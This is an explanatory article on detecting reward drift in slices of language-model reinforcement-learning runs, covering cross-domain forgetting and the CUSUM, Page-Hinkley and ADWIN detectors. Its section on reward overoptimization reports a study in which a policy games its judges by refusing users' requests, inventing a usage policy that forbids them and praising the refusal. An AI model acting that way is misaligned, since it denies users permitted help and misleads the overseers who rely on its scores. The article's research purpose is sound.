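# Detecting Reward Drift in Slices of a Training Run with Sequential Change-Point Tests

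## What does it mean for reward to drift in one slice of a training run?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply it once the model can already write and follow instructions. The model being trained is called the policy, and each training step repeats the same loop. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the policy produces several responses to each. A rollout is one response, or one whole episode if the task takes many actions. A scorer gives every rollout a number, called the reward. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely, so the next batch goes to a slightly different policy. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training environments automatically, describes a simple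 version of this loop in which the trainer samples a question, the policy generates a group of candidate answers, a verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and the optimiser takes a gradient step.

Rewards come from several kinds of scorer, and one run often mixes them. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such a mixture for a family of open language models. A rule-based verifier compares maths answers with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Code runs against test cases. Small functions check whether a response obeys the constraints in its prompt. For general chat, where no program can check the answer, a second language model acts as judge and gives a score between 0 and 1. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on these rewards for 750 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. Other runs use a reward model, which is a network trained on preferences between responses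 to score them.

A slice is a defined subset of the prompts or episodes, such as a domain, language, difficulty band or environment, whose rewards are tracked separately. Its reward stream consists of those rewards in order of arrival, or their mean at each step. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) plots reward separately for code, logic, tables, science, maths and simulation. Streams from the same run can differ. In the training curves for the 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3*, overall reward and maths reward rise steadily, while code reward fluctuates.

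### How the average hides a falling slice

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) writes the objective of training on several domains as a weighted sum:

J = μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ + … + μₘRₘ

Here each R is the policy's expected reward on one domain, and each μ is the share of prompts that come from it. The optimiser increases J, but J can rise without every R rising, and a drop in R on a domain with a small μ lowers J very little. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) notes that joint training often produces uneven gains across domains.

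A constructed example, with invented numbers throughout, gives a feel for the sizes. Each training step has 160 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and every rollout earns 0 or 1. Slice A has 5% of the prompts, which makes 8 prompts and 64 rollouts a step. Its mean reward climbs from 0.30 at the start to 0.60 by step 300, then drops to 0.50 and stays there. Over the period of that drop, the mean of all the other slices rises by 0.02. The change in the overall average is

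0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.019 − 0.005 = +0.014

So the average rises, but by slightly less than the 0.019 it would have gained if slice A had held its level. That small shortfall is the only sign of the loss in the average. For the average to stop rising, slice A would have to fall by 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.38, from 0.60 to 0.22, which is well below where it began.

Comparing the final policy with the initial one does not reveal the decline either, since slice A started at 0.30 and is at 0.50 after the drop. The decline is visible only relative to the slice's peak reward.

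Looking at slice A directly is better, but the drop is still hard to see. In the constructed example, the slice's mean at a single step has a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is larger than the drop of 0.10, because there are only eight prompts and the rollouts for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Under a normal approximation, a step from after the drop has a higher mean than a step from just before it about 29% of the time. A person watching the plot would see a jagged line that had perhaps stopped climbing.

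### Four reasons for a slice's mean to move

A drop in slice A's mean reward can have four causes. The mean at step t depends on the prompts that enter the slice at that step, the policy that answers them, and the scorer that marks the answers, and any of these can change. The policy accounts for two of the four causes because it can change in two ways that call for opposite reactions.

Expected learning is the ordinary reason for reward to change. The optimiser is supposed to raise rewards, on many tasks quickly at first and then more slowly, and some fluctuation is normal. The climb from 0.30 to 0.60 in the constructed example is expected learning. A plateau is too, if the policy has already learned most of what it can from the slice.

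Degradation is a lasting fall in how well the policy does on the slice, beyond what normal learning produces. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading responses against written criteria, reports a training run with such a decline. Mean reward on its 321 training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the next two. The score on 81 separate validation prompts also fell, from a peak of 0.795 at step 25 to 0.629 at step 45. Each pass used the same pool of training prompts, so a shift toward harder questions is unlikely to explain the fall in reward. The decline was visible in the overall reward curve because it affected the whole run. The same decline in a slice making up 5% of a larger mixture would have been much easier to miss.

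The scorer can change while the policy stays as good as it was. Developers fix bugs in test suites, replace one judge model with another, or reword the judge's instructions. *CogEvol* (2026), a paper on generating interactive learning pages, shows how much rewording can matter. To find judge prompts that could separate good pages from mediocre ones, its developers compared the spread of scores that revised prompts produced on a held-out set of pages. Under the prompts they chose, the mean score for scientific correctness fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got the maximum. They made this revision while developing the reward, but a team that made it in the middle of a run would see a sudden drop in every slice the judge scores, even though the policy had not changed.

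Some training schemes deliberately change the scorer during training. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a design for a recommendation system in which better policy outputs give the evaluator richer training signals, which in turn improve the reward model. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean something different late in such a run than it did early on.

The prompts can change as well. *RISE-RL* (2026) reports an example from a reproduction of RuscaRL, an earlier method that initially puts the grading criteria into the prompt as scaffolding and later removes them. When most of the scaffolding disappeared after about 100 steps, reward collapsed abruptly in both settings tested, writing and chat. It recovered gradually but was still below its initial level when training ended. The first part of the collapse probably reflects the loss of hints that made high-scoring answers easy, rather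 than a sudden decline in the policy. The lost hints may not explain the whole shortfall at the end, since *RISE-RL* also raises the possibility that the disruption itself limited how good the policy could become. In that case, the change in prompts would have affected the policy too.

The mix of prompts can also change without anyone scheduling it. The update in *Olmo 3* compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the eight rollouts for its prompt. If all eight rewards are identical, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so the trainer discards the group and draws others to fill the batch. This filter makes sense for training but complicates monitoring. For example, a policy might answer half of a slice's prompts correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, then master the first half completely. The mean reward over all prompts would rise from 0.70 to 0.75, but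 the mean logged after the filter would fall from about 0.62 to 0.50, because the mastered prompts would have dropped out. It therefore helps to know where in the pipeline a reward is logged before building a monitor on it.

### Why a rise can be bad news

So far, this section has treated a higher reward as a better result, which is true only to the extent that the scorer measures what people want. The reward is a proxy for quality, and training optimises the proxy. A maths verifier with correct reference answers is a fairly close proxy, closer than a judge model's opinion of an essay. When the proxy is loose, optimisation tends to raise the score in ways that don't improve quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term reward overoptimization for what happens when the proxy score keeps improving while actual quality stalls and then gets worse.

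Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced this pattern under controlled conditions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used scores from a strong "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards for training policies. The gold-standard judge only evaluated the resulting policies, as a frozen judge, meaning a scorer that stays unchanged during training and serves for comparison. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold-standard scores rose for a while and then fell. Monitoring only the training reward would have missed this fall. Larger judges delayed it but did not prevent it.

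The second half of the experiment shows that a frozen judge, used as a second opinion, can itself be wrong. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the policies improved under the gold-standard judge as well, slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy they examined most closely had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. This pattern appeared throughout more than 100 examples they checked by hand, and both judges gave it high scores. The training reward ended close to its maximum and the gold-standard scores rose, so a detector set to look for lasting falls would have reported nothing on either stream. A policy can therefore get worse at what people want whether its scores rise or fall.

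### Detecting a change while the run continues

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the well-developed statistical theory of detecting changes in streams of numbers. In the basic setting, the observations follow one probability distribution during normal operation and switch to another at an unknown time called the change point. A detector computes a statistic from the observations so far and raises an alarm when that statistic reaches a threshold. An alarm before the change point is a false alarm. The detection delay is the time from the change point to an alarm that follows it.

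Their opening illustration uses a stream of random numbers with standard deviation 1 whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, their detector raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make the detector quicker, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112 on the same data.

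One of the main runs in *Olmo 3* averaged about 1,000 seconds a step. In the constructed example, where the change point is at step 300, a detection delay of 40 steps at that pace would mean about 11 hours of training on a policy that has already gotten worse. A false alarm takes an engineer's attention and may mean pausing many machines.

The theory's basic setting assumes a period of normal operation in which the distribution stays fixed (a stationary stream), but a learning policy's reward stream is nonstationary by design, since every update is meant to change the distribution of rewards. In the constructed example, slice A gains 0.001 a step on average for its first 300 steps. Read literally, the definition puts a change point at every one of those steps, although all of the changes are welcome. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes a related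 point about systems already in use. Drift there can come from the prompts, the model, its tools or the feedback it receives, and a fixed baseline (a constant reference level) may be inadequate when agents learn. Before a detector can look for degradation in training, someone has to decide how the slice's reward should behave at step 300 if all is well.

Drift is much easier to detect after a run has finished. With the complete log, an analyst can compare long stretches on both sides of every candidate change point and choose the split that fits best. Xie and colleagues distinguish this offline, retrospective problem from the sequential one, where the data arrive one at a time and the aim is to react as soon as possible. In the constructed example, averaging 25 steps on each side of step 300 would reduce the noise in each average to about 0.026, if the steps are independent, and the drop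 of 0.10 would stand out. This comparison isn't possible at step 301 because the later 25 steps haven't happened yet.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every step produces too many false alarms. A test with a 5% chance of a false positive, applied separately to each of 300 steps, gives 15 false alarms on average when nothing is wrong. Sequential methods use thresholds that account for the repeated testing. Retrospective analysis can still help, for example by identifying which data or code change came just before the fall in reward, but by then the run has used its compute. The first run of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* took about 15 days.

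## Do some slices get worse while the average improves?

Some slices do get worse while the average improves, at least in runs that train on one domain after another. Several research groups in 2026 trained small language models this way, tested them between stages, and found one domain's score falling while the average over all domains rose. When training on one domain lowers performance on another, the effect is called cross-domain interference. It is usually called forgetting when it weakens something the policy learned earlier in the run. There is less evidence for runs that mix every domain into each batch, as the constructed example does.

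### Falls behind a rising average

The simplest test is to train on one domain and measure the others. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, did this with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 8,000 prompts each for maths, general chat and instruction following. Training on chat alone raised the chat average from 37.9 to 45.1 and instruction following from 28.7 to 30.7, but maths fell from 53.5 to 51.6. They summarise each run by its mean change on the two untrained domains, which is only +0.1 for the chat run because the gain in instruction following offsets the loss in maths. Training on maths alone, or on instruction following alone, lowered scores in each of the other two domains by about a point.

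They also trained the model on the three domains in sequence, first instruction following, then chat, then maths. Instruction following reached 38.6 after its stage, then fell to 36.9 after chat and 36.7 after maths, losing about a fifth of its gain. The last 0.2 could easily be noise, since they used one random seed and benchmark scores vary by around a point on repeated sampling. Maths had a bigger loss, dropping from 52.7 to 48.1 during the chat stage while the average over all benchmarks rose from 43.2 to 43.5. Their measure of regression excludes this drop because it counts only domains that have already been trained.

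These numbers need independent confirmation. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues list scores of 35.7, 35.4 and 43.9 on three chat benchmarks. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same base model, lists the same three scores for a different training order, with two of them under different benchmarks. Other figures in the two papers also match. The earlier paper has no results corresponding to those for Qwen3-4B, so those can't be checked against it.

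A separate experiment shows the same pattern. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order, with 5,120 examples per domain. Maths peaked at 66.49 after its own stage, then fell to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. In that last stage, the four-domain average rose from 63.76 to 64.25 because creative writing gained almost five points. The same model judged creative writing in both training and evaluation, so its scores may have risen more than the writing improved. The maths scores avoid this problem because a program checks the answers. Each result comes from a single training run, but a loss of nearly nine points is unlikely to be due to chance.

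A domain average can also hide losses. Over the full sequence in *CARE-RL*, the chat average rose from 37.9 to 42.1 while one of its three components, a creative writing benchmark, fell from 45.0 to 39.8, so a monitor that treated chat as a single slice would have reported an improvement.

### Slices that learn less than they should

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat and maths in both orders, making two passes through each domain's data. They found ordinary forgetting, with the chat score falling from 47.9 after chat training to 41.0 after later maths training. They also describe an effect they call rigidity. When maths came first, later training on chat raised the chat score only to 38.3, compared with 47.9 when chat training started from the base model. The shortfall was small in the other order, where the maths score reached 60.4, compared with 61.3 after maths training alone.

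They attribute the shortfall to low entropy, where entropy measures how varied the policy's choices of next word are. Maths training tends to lower entropy and chat training to raise it, so a policy trained on maths first explores fewer kinds of chat response. The measured entropy curves fit this explanation but don't prove that low entropy caused the shortfall.

Rigidity is hard for a monitor to detect because the slice's reward never falls. It climbs and levels off, as it would in normal learning, and only a comparison with another run reveals that it levelled off about ten points too low. The same problem applies to the mixed runs in this paper. An even mix of chat and maths ended at 38.0 on chat and 58.9 on maths, below the policies trained on either domain alone. Mixing therefore led to lower final scores, but this doesn't show that either score declined during the run.

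### Falls that reverse

Some lost performance returns quickly with further training. After their final stage, Ding and colleagues gave the policy a short extra round of maths training. The maths score rose from 57.66 to 66.04, almost its earlier peak, and the scores in the other three domains each changed by less than a point. They saw the same fall and recovery, on a smaller scale, in a model from the Phi family.

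Ding and colleagues also recovered part of the loss without any training. The question-answering stage had left most parameters almost unchanged, and the neurons it changed most were largely different from those that maths training had changed. But the two domains use many of the same neurons when the model produces an answer, so changes made for one can disrupt the other. The researchers selected neurons that both domains use and that the question-answering stage had pushed in a conflicting direction, then undid that stage's changes to them. Undoing a selected 1.3% recovered about a fifth of the maths loss, while undoing a random 1.3% recovered nothing. A broader selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57%, so the network had evidently kept much of its maths ability.

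In both cases someone intervened, but *ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports recoveries without a return to the affected material. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models on a single maths problem per stage, for three stages. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 36.05 to 35.46 after the first stage and 33.53 after the second, then returned to exactly 36.05 after the third. Its average over four benchmarks stayed above the starting value throughout. After the second stage, the average was higher only because the model got one more question right on a 30-question exam, so both the dip in the olympiad score and the rise in the average could be noise.

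The same paper also tracks the training problems themselves, with 16 attempts at each. Its results show that a drop on one problem can reverse without help, but doesn't always. The 8-billion-parameter model learned its first problem perfectly, got worse at it while training on others, and then partly recovered, ending at 11 correct attempts out of 16. The smaller model fell from 5 correct attempts to 1 on its first problem while training on it, and ended at 0.

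When an alarm fires, nobody can yet tell whether the fall will last, so it is hard to call it degradation. In the constructed example, an engineer looking at slice A at step 320 cannot know that it will stay down. Whether a fall lasts also depends on what the run trains on next. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, maths stayed down through two stages because those stages contained no maths prompts, and it might have recovered sooner if some had stayed in the mix.

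It makes sense to treat an alarm as evidence of a fall in a slice's reward, and to call the fall degradation only if it persists for a stated number of steps under the planned training. If an engineer intervenes and the slice recovers, the alarm may still have been correct. A temporary dip can also do lasting harm if the run ends during it, because the dip remains in the policy people use.

### When does forgetting appear?

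There is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trains on domains in sequence, argues that reinforcement learning resists forgetting and that later stages rarely lower the scores earned in earlier ones. The usual explanation is that the policy learns from responses it generated itself, so each update stays fairly close to what it already does. However, much of the research behind this view compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and a method can forget less than fine-tuning does while still losing nine points on maths.

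The next table shows one drop between consecutive checkpoints from each study, including *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Model | Training during the fall | Score that fell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Chat | Maths, 52.7 to 48.1 | 43.2 to 43.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Creative writing | Maths, 59.90 to 57.66 | 63.76 to 64.25 |
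| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | One maths problem | Olympiad problems, 35.46 to 33.53 | 54.09 to 54.30 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Chat, 47.9 to 41.0 | 51.4 to 50.7 (maths and chat only) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths | Science, 38.3 to 25.4 | No comparable figure |

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on when each view holds, because they tried many orders with one model and one recipe. They used 5,000 problems each from maths, science, logic and puzzles, and trained on every ordered pair of domains. In eight of the twelve pairs, training on the second domain changed the score on the first by at most 1.1 points, as *Nemotron-Cascade* would suggest. The exceptions include science, which fell 12.9 points after subsequent training on maths, and logic, which fell 5.1 points after subsequent training on science. Training on maths before science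 avoided the loss in science, whose score ended at 40.8, slightly higher than after training on science alone.

Order mattered just as much with three domains. Training on logic, then maths, then science gave an average score of 70.0, about the same as three separate policies each tested on its own domain. The reverse order gave 56.3. Mixing all three domains in every batch gave 71.9, better than any sequence, although the maths score ended about two points below that of the maths-only policy. A team that tried only one order could therefore reasonably conclude that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting or a lot, depending on which order it chose.

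No rule has emerged for choosing the order of the domains. Cai and colleagues recommend putting chat before maths because chat keeps entropy high, but in their runs the first domain loses more in that order than in the reverse. Yang and colleagues say they cannot explain why the order matters.

Reward design also matters. When Cai and colleagues trained a policy on maths, then chat, then instruction following, its final maths score was 0.9, against 59.9 when chat came first. The maths test includes grade-school problems, and the policy's score on general knowledge and logic puzzles held up, so the near-zero score suggests that the policy stopped presenting its answers in the expected form. Cai and colleagues don't diagnose this case, but a related experiment is consistent with that explanation. When the maths stage rewarded only correctness, maths accuracy dropped sharply during the chat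 stage that followed. When the reward also required the reasoning and the answer to appear between fixed markers in the right order, accuracy started lower but kept rising through the chat stage.

All five studies in the table used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how often slices regress in much larger models. But developers who train in sequence plan for regressions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the successor to *Nemotron-Cascade* keeps the best checkpoint for each domain as a teacher and uses it to recover lost performance after each stage.

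### Checkpoint scores are not reward streams

Nearly all the numbers above come from testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy, on separate benchmarks. The staged run in *CARE-RL* has four checkpoints, including the starting model. These are enough to show that maths scores fell during the chat stage, but not when the fall began or how fast it was. A sequential detector would instead use a slice's training reward at every step. That record is longer and noisier, and its scores come from whatever the run is optimising.

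In a staged run, that record doesn't exist for the slice that is getting worse. Once the maths stage ends, the trainer draws no more maths prompts and the maths reward stream stops. A detector reading training rewards would have missed every fall in the table except possibly the one in *ReSI-Math*, where all the training is maths. Catching the others requires running a fixed set of prompts from each earlier domain every few steps and recording the rewards.

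Mixed runs keep every stream going, but these papers mostly report final scores. In the mixed runs on Qwen3-4B models by Ding and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, every domain average finished above its starting value. Slice A in the constructed example also finishes above its starting value, even though it drops during the run. Final scores therefore can't rule out that kind of decline in a mixed run or show how common it is.

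Scores logged during training also can't be substituted for final evaluation scores, and a threshold set on one would not work on the other. Yang and colleagues' maths-only policy scored 66.3 on the curve logged during training and 82.8 in the final evaluation, on the same 500-problem test. For logic, the logged score was higher than the final one, at 97.7 compared with 88.1.

Those logged curves are still the closest thing in this literature to the data a detector would monitor. They track accuracy on a science test through the second stage of training, after the policy has learned science. Accuracy stays roughly level when the second stage is logic or puzzles, but declines gradually when it is maths. The constructed example instead assumes a sudden drop at a single step.

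## How do CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN work?

CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN all test for a change in the mean of a stream. CUSUM adds up how far recent values fall short of a known normal level. Page-Hinkley does nearly the same, but estimates the normal level from the stream itself. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and compares its older part with its newer part. The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for inspecting factory output. ADWIN came half a century later from research on concept drift, which is change in a machine-learning model's data while the model is in use.

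The standard formulas assume a stable mean before the change, so this section simplifies the constructed example. Suppose slice A's mean reward has levelled off at 0.60 and drops to 0.50 after step 300. The step means still have a standard deviation of 0.13 and are independent of each other.

### CUSUM

The name is short for "cumulative sum". Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the method by comparing two explanations of the data. Either every value comes from a distribution f₀, or the values come from f₀ up to some step and from a different distribution f₁ after that. For a single value x, the log-likelihood ratio is

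z = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The log-likelihood ratio z is positive if x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if x is less probable. Because the values are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. The sum of z from a candidate change time to the present therefore measures the evidence for a change at that time.

Nobody knows the change time in advance, so CUSUM uses the largest of these sums over all candidate times. The candidates include "no change yet", which has an empty sum of zero. CUSUM doesn't have to recompute all the sums at each step, because a new value adds the same z to every existing sum. The largest one stays the largest, unless it drops below zero and the empty sum replaces it:

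T_t = max(0, T_(t−1) + z_t)

So the detector only has to remember one number.

For a fall in the mean, suppose that the step means follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the mean goes from m₀ to m₀ − d. When the two normal densities go into the ratio, the x² terms cancel and leave

z = (d / σ²) × (m₀ − x − d/2)

The factor d/σ² is a constant, so dropping it only changes the units of the statistic. With k in place of d/2, this gives the usual form:

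S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + m₀ − x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t ≥ h

This is why k should be half the fall. The two bell curves have the same width, so they cross halfway between their means. For a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 they cross at 0.55, which is m₀ − k with k = 0.05. A step mean below 0.55 is more probable under the curve centered at 0.50 and raises S, while one above 0.55 lowers S. Wang and Xie point out that CUSUM works well if the average increment is negative before the change and positive after it. Here the averages are −0.05 and +0.05.

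The table shows six steps of the constructed example, with m₀ = 0.60, k = 0.05 and h = 1.20. The statistic is zero after step 298, and the drop starts at step 301.

| Step | Mean reward x | 0.60 − x − 0.05 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0.52 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0 (the sum would be −0.12) |
| 301 | 0.47 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 302 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 303 | 0.34 | +0.21 | 0.26 |
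| 304 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

After four steps at the lower level, S is still far below 1.20. It gains 0.05 a step on average, so it takes about 24 steps to reach the threshold. The threshold h = 1.20 corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 1.20 × 0.10 / 0.13², or about 7.1. At an alarm, the data since the best-fitting change time are therefore about 1,200 times as probable with the drop as without it.

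The reset at zero, which happens at step 300 in the table, keeps past good performance from hiding a later fall. Without it, the sum would drop by an average of 0.05 per step while nothing was wrong, reaching about −15 after 300 steps. Once the fall began, the sum would need another 300 steps to climb back to zero, and then the usual 24 to reach the threshold.

The last reset also gives an estimate of when the change happened. In the table, S was last at zero at step 300, so the estimated first step after the change is 301, which is correct. But the estimate can be far off. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook on quality control, uses seven simulated values with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, followed by eight whose mean is about 6.6 higher. A CUSUM for rises raises an alarm at the twelfth value, the fifth after the shift. Its statistic was last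 at zero at the first value, so the estimated start of the change is the second value instead of the eighth.

The textbook chapter uses a k of 0.5 and an h of 5, both measured in standard deviations. In the same units, the constructed example has a k of about 0.38 and an h of about 9.2. Settings from one stream therefore need to be rescaled before they are used on another.

A CUSUM tuned for a fall of 0.10 also detects other falls, at different speeds. If slice A collapsed from 0.60 to 0.20, S would gain 0.35 a step and cross the threshold in about four steps. A fall of 0.06 would add only 0.01 a step, so the alarm would take about 120 steps unless noise triggered it sooner. With a fall of exactly 0.05, the statistic has no upward trend, and any alarm comes from noise. So k also acts as a tolerance, since the detector mostly ignores falls smaller than k.

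Wang and Xie describe several options for when the size of the fall is unknown. One is to run a few CUSUMs side by side with different values of k. Another, adaptive CUSUM, estimates the new mean as the data arrive. The generalised likelihood ratio procedure searches over both the time and the size of the change, so it has to store past values, usually in a window of limited length. For a single slice with one value per step, the extra computation is trivial.

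Plain CUSUM is optimal when its assumptions hold, meaning that no other detector with at least the same average run length has a shorter worst-case expected delay. As Wang and Xie recount, Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. But the result requires independent values and exact knowledge of both distributions. The constructed example specifies m₀ and σ exactly, whereas on a real slice they would have to be estimated. An estimate of m₀ that was too high by 0.05 would remove all of the downward pull that normally keeps S near zero.

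*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the version that detects rises, in which the statistic adds the latest value minus a tolerance, and suggests replacing the maximum with a minimum to detect falls. The sign of the tolerance also has to change. Otherwise the statistic moves toward its threshold by the tolerance at every step, and with the numbers used here it would raise a false alarm about every 24 steps on a stable stream. The simplest way to avoid this is to feed m₀ − x into the original version, so that a fall in reward becomes a rise in the input.

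Gama and colleagues reset the statistic to zero after an alarm. If slice A stays at 0.50 and m₀ stays at 0.60, the statistic climbs again and raises another alarm roughly 24 steps later. The repeated alarms all come from the same fall, so whoever runs the monitor has to either silence them or choose a new m₀.

### Page-Hinkley

Page-Hinkley removes the need to know m₀. It measures each value against the running mean, which is the average of everything in the stream so far. The version for falls keeps a cumulative deviation

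D_t = sum over i ≤ t of (x_i − x̄_i + k)

where x̄_i is the running mean up to step i. It also keeps M_t, the highest value that D has reached, and raises an alarm when M_t − D_t ≥ h. Gama and colleagues call the two settings δ and λ instead of k and h, and give the mirror-image version for rises, with a running minimum.

On a stable stream, the values scatter around the running mean, so the added k makes D climb and set new highs. If the mean falls by more than k, D turns downward and the gap below its high grows. This gap plays the same role as S in CUSUM. If D starts at zero and uses a fixed m₀ instead of the running mean, the gap equals S, and each new high of D corresponds to a reset of S to zero.

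Each term in the sum has to subtract the running mean at that step, which requires storing only a few numbers. Gama and colleagues' printed formula, read literally, subtracts the latest running mean from every value, so the deviations cancel exactly and only the accumulated tolerance remains.

The running mean makes little difference when the history is long and stable. If slice A averaged exactly 0.60 over its first 298 steps, the six steps in the table move the running mean by less than 0.002. The Page-Hinkley gap after step 304 is then 0.26, the same as the CUSUM statistic to two decimals.

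Over a longer period the difference matters, because the running mean includes the values that came after the drop. The lower rewards pull it down, and each later shortfall then looks smaller. Ignoring noise, j steps after the drop the expected increment is

0.10 × 300 / (300 + j) − 0.05

This starts near 0.05 and shrinks. The gap reaches 1.20 after about 27 steps, compared with 24 for CUSUM.

A short history is a much bigger problem. If the drop came after only 30 stable steps, the running mean would fall to 0.55 after another 30, and the expected increment would be zero. The gap would peak at about 0.55 and then shrink, so Page-Hinkley would raise an alarm only if noise pushed the gap over the threshold. With these settings, the test needs a little over 60 stable steps before the drop for the gap to reach the threshold without noise. A slow fall causes the same problem because the running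 mean has time to fall too.

One way to limit this is to stop updating the mean after a stretch of data that someone has judged normal. Page-Hinkley then becomes CUSUM with an estimated m₀, and any error in the estimate affects every later increment.

### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) averages data over a window that grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they don't. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007) so that users don't have to guess in advance how quickly a stream changes. A fixed window requires that guess, because a long window reacts slowly and a short one gives noisy averages.

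When a new value arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window. It then splits the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a limit called the cut bound, ADWIN removes old values from the window and repeats the comparison until no split exceeds the bound. Software that uses ADWIN as a detector treats the removal of old values as an alarm. Since the test responds to rises as well as falls, a monitor for degradation also has to check that the newer average is lower.

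The cut bound depends on the lengths of the two parts and on a confidence parameter δ. In the original paper's basic version, for values between 0 and 1,

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2r) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/r = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages of independent, bounded values can stray by chance. The n inside the logarithm accounts for the many splits that ADWIN tests at each step. If the mean is constant throughout the window, ADWIN shortens the window at any given step with probability at most δ.

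For two parts of 100 step means each and δ = 0.002, n is 200 and r is 50, so

ε = √( ln(400,000) / 100 ) = √(12.90 / 100) ≈ 0.36

Bifet and Gavaldà also give a tighter version that uses the variance σ² of the values in the window:

ε = √( (2/r) × σ² × ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3r)) × ln(2n/δ)

With σ = 0.13, this comes to 0.09 + 0.16, or about 0.25. By coincidence, Gama and colleagues' version of the Hoeffding bound also gives 0.25. They define r as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, twice its value in the original, which makes the bound smaller. This smaller bound does not follow from Hoeffding's inequality, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

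Either way, ADWIN would miss slice A's fall of 0.10 with 100 steps on each side. The difference between two averages of 100 step means has a standard error of about 0.018, so the fall is more than five times the noise. ADWIN still misses it because its bound has to hold for almost any distribution. The Hoeffding version allows for a standard deviation of up to 0.5, nearly four times the true one. The variance-based version corrects for that, but its second term, which guards against rare extreme values, is 0.16 by itself, more than the fall.

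Raising δ doesn't help much, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Gama and colleagues mention a default of 0.2, which is 100 times looser. At that setting, the bounds for the same two parts would be about 0.29 and 0.17, still well above 0.10.

With equal parts, the variance-based bound falls to 0.10 once each side has 350 to 400 steps, and the Hoeffding bound once each has nearly 1,600. In the constructed example, the older part has only the 300 steps before the drop, so ADWIN would typically need around 500 steps after it with the variance-based bound. With the Hoeffding bound, no number of later steps would bring the bound below 0.10, because the 300 earlier steps limit the precision of the comparison. CUSUM needs about 24 steps. Even for a collapse from 0.60 to 0.20, ADWIN would take about 40 steps and CUSUM four.

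That comparison favors CUSUM, which is given the correct mean and the size of the fall in advance. ADWIN needs only a known range and a confidence parameter. Its delays are long, but its limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

Another option is to feed ADWIN the individual rewards instead of the step means. Slice A has 64 rollouts a step, so two 100-step parts would hold 6,400 rewards each, and the variance-based bound would fall to about 0.05. ADWIN would then detect a difference of 0.10. However, the guarantee assumes independent values, and rollouts for the same prompt are correlated, so the actual false alarm rate could be much higher than δ.

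Checking every split of a long window takes time and memory. Bifet and Gavaldà's more efficient version, ADWIN2, groups the values and stores summary statistics for each group, using small groups for recent values and larger ones for older values. It tests splits only at the boundaries between groups, and its memory use grows with the logarithm of the window length. These savings matter for streams with millions of values, but much less for a training run with a few hundred steps.

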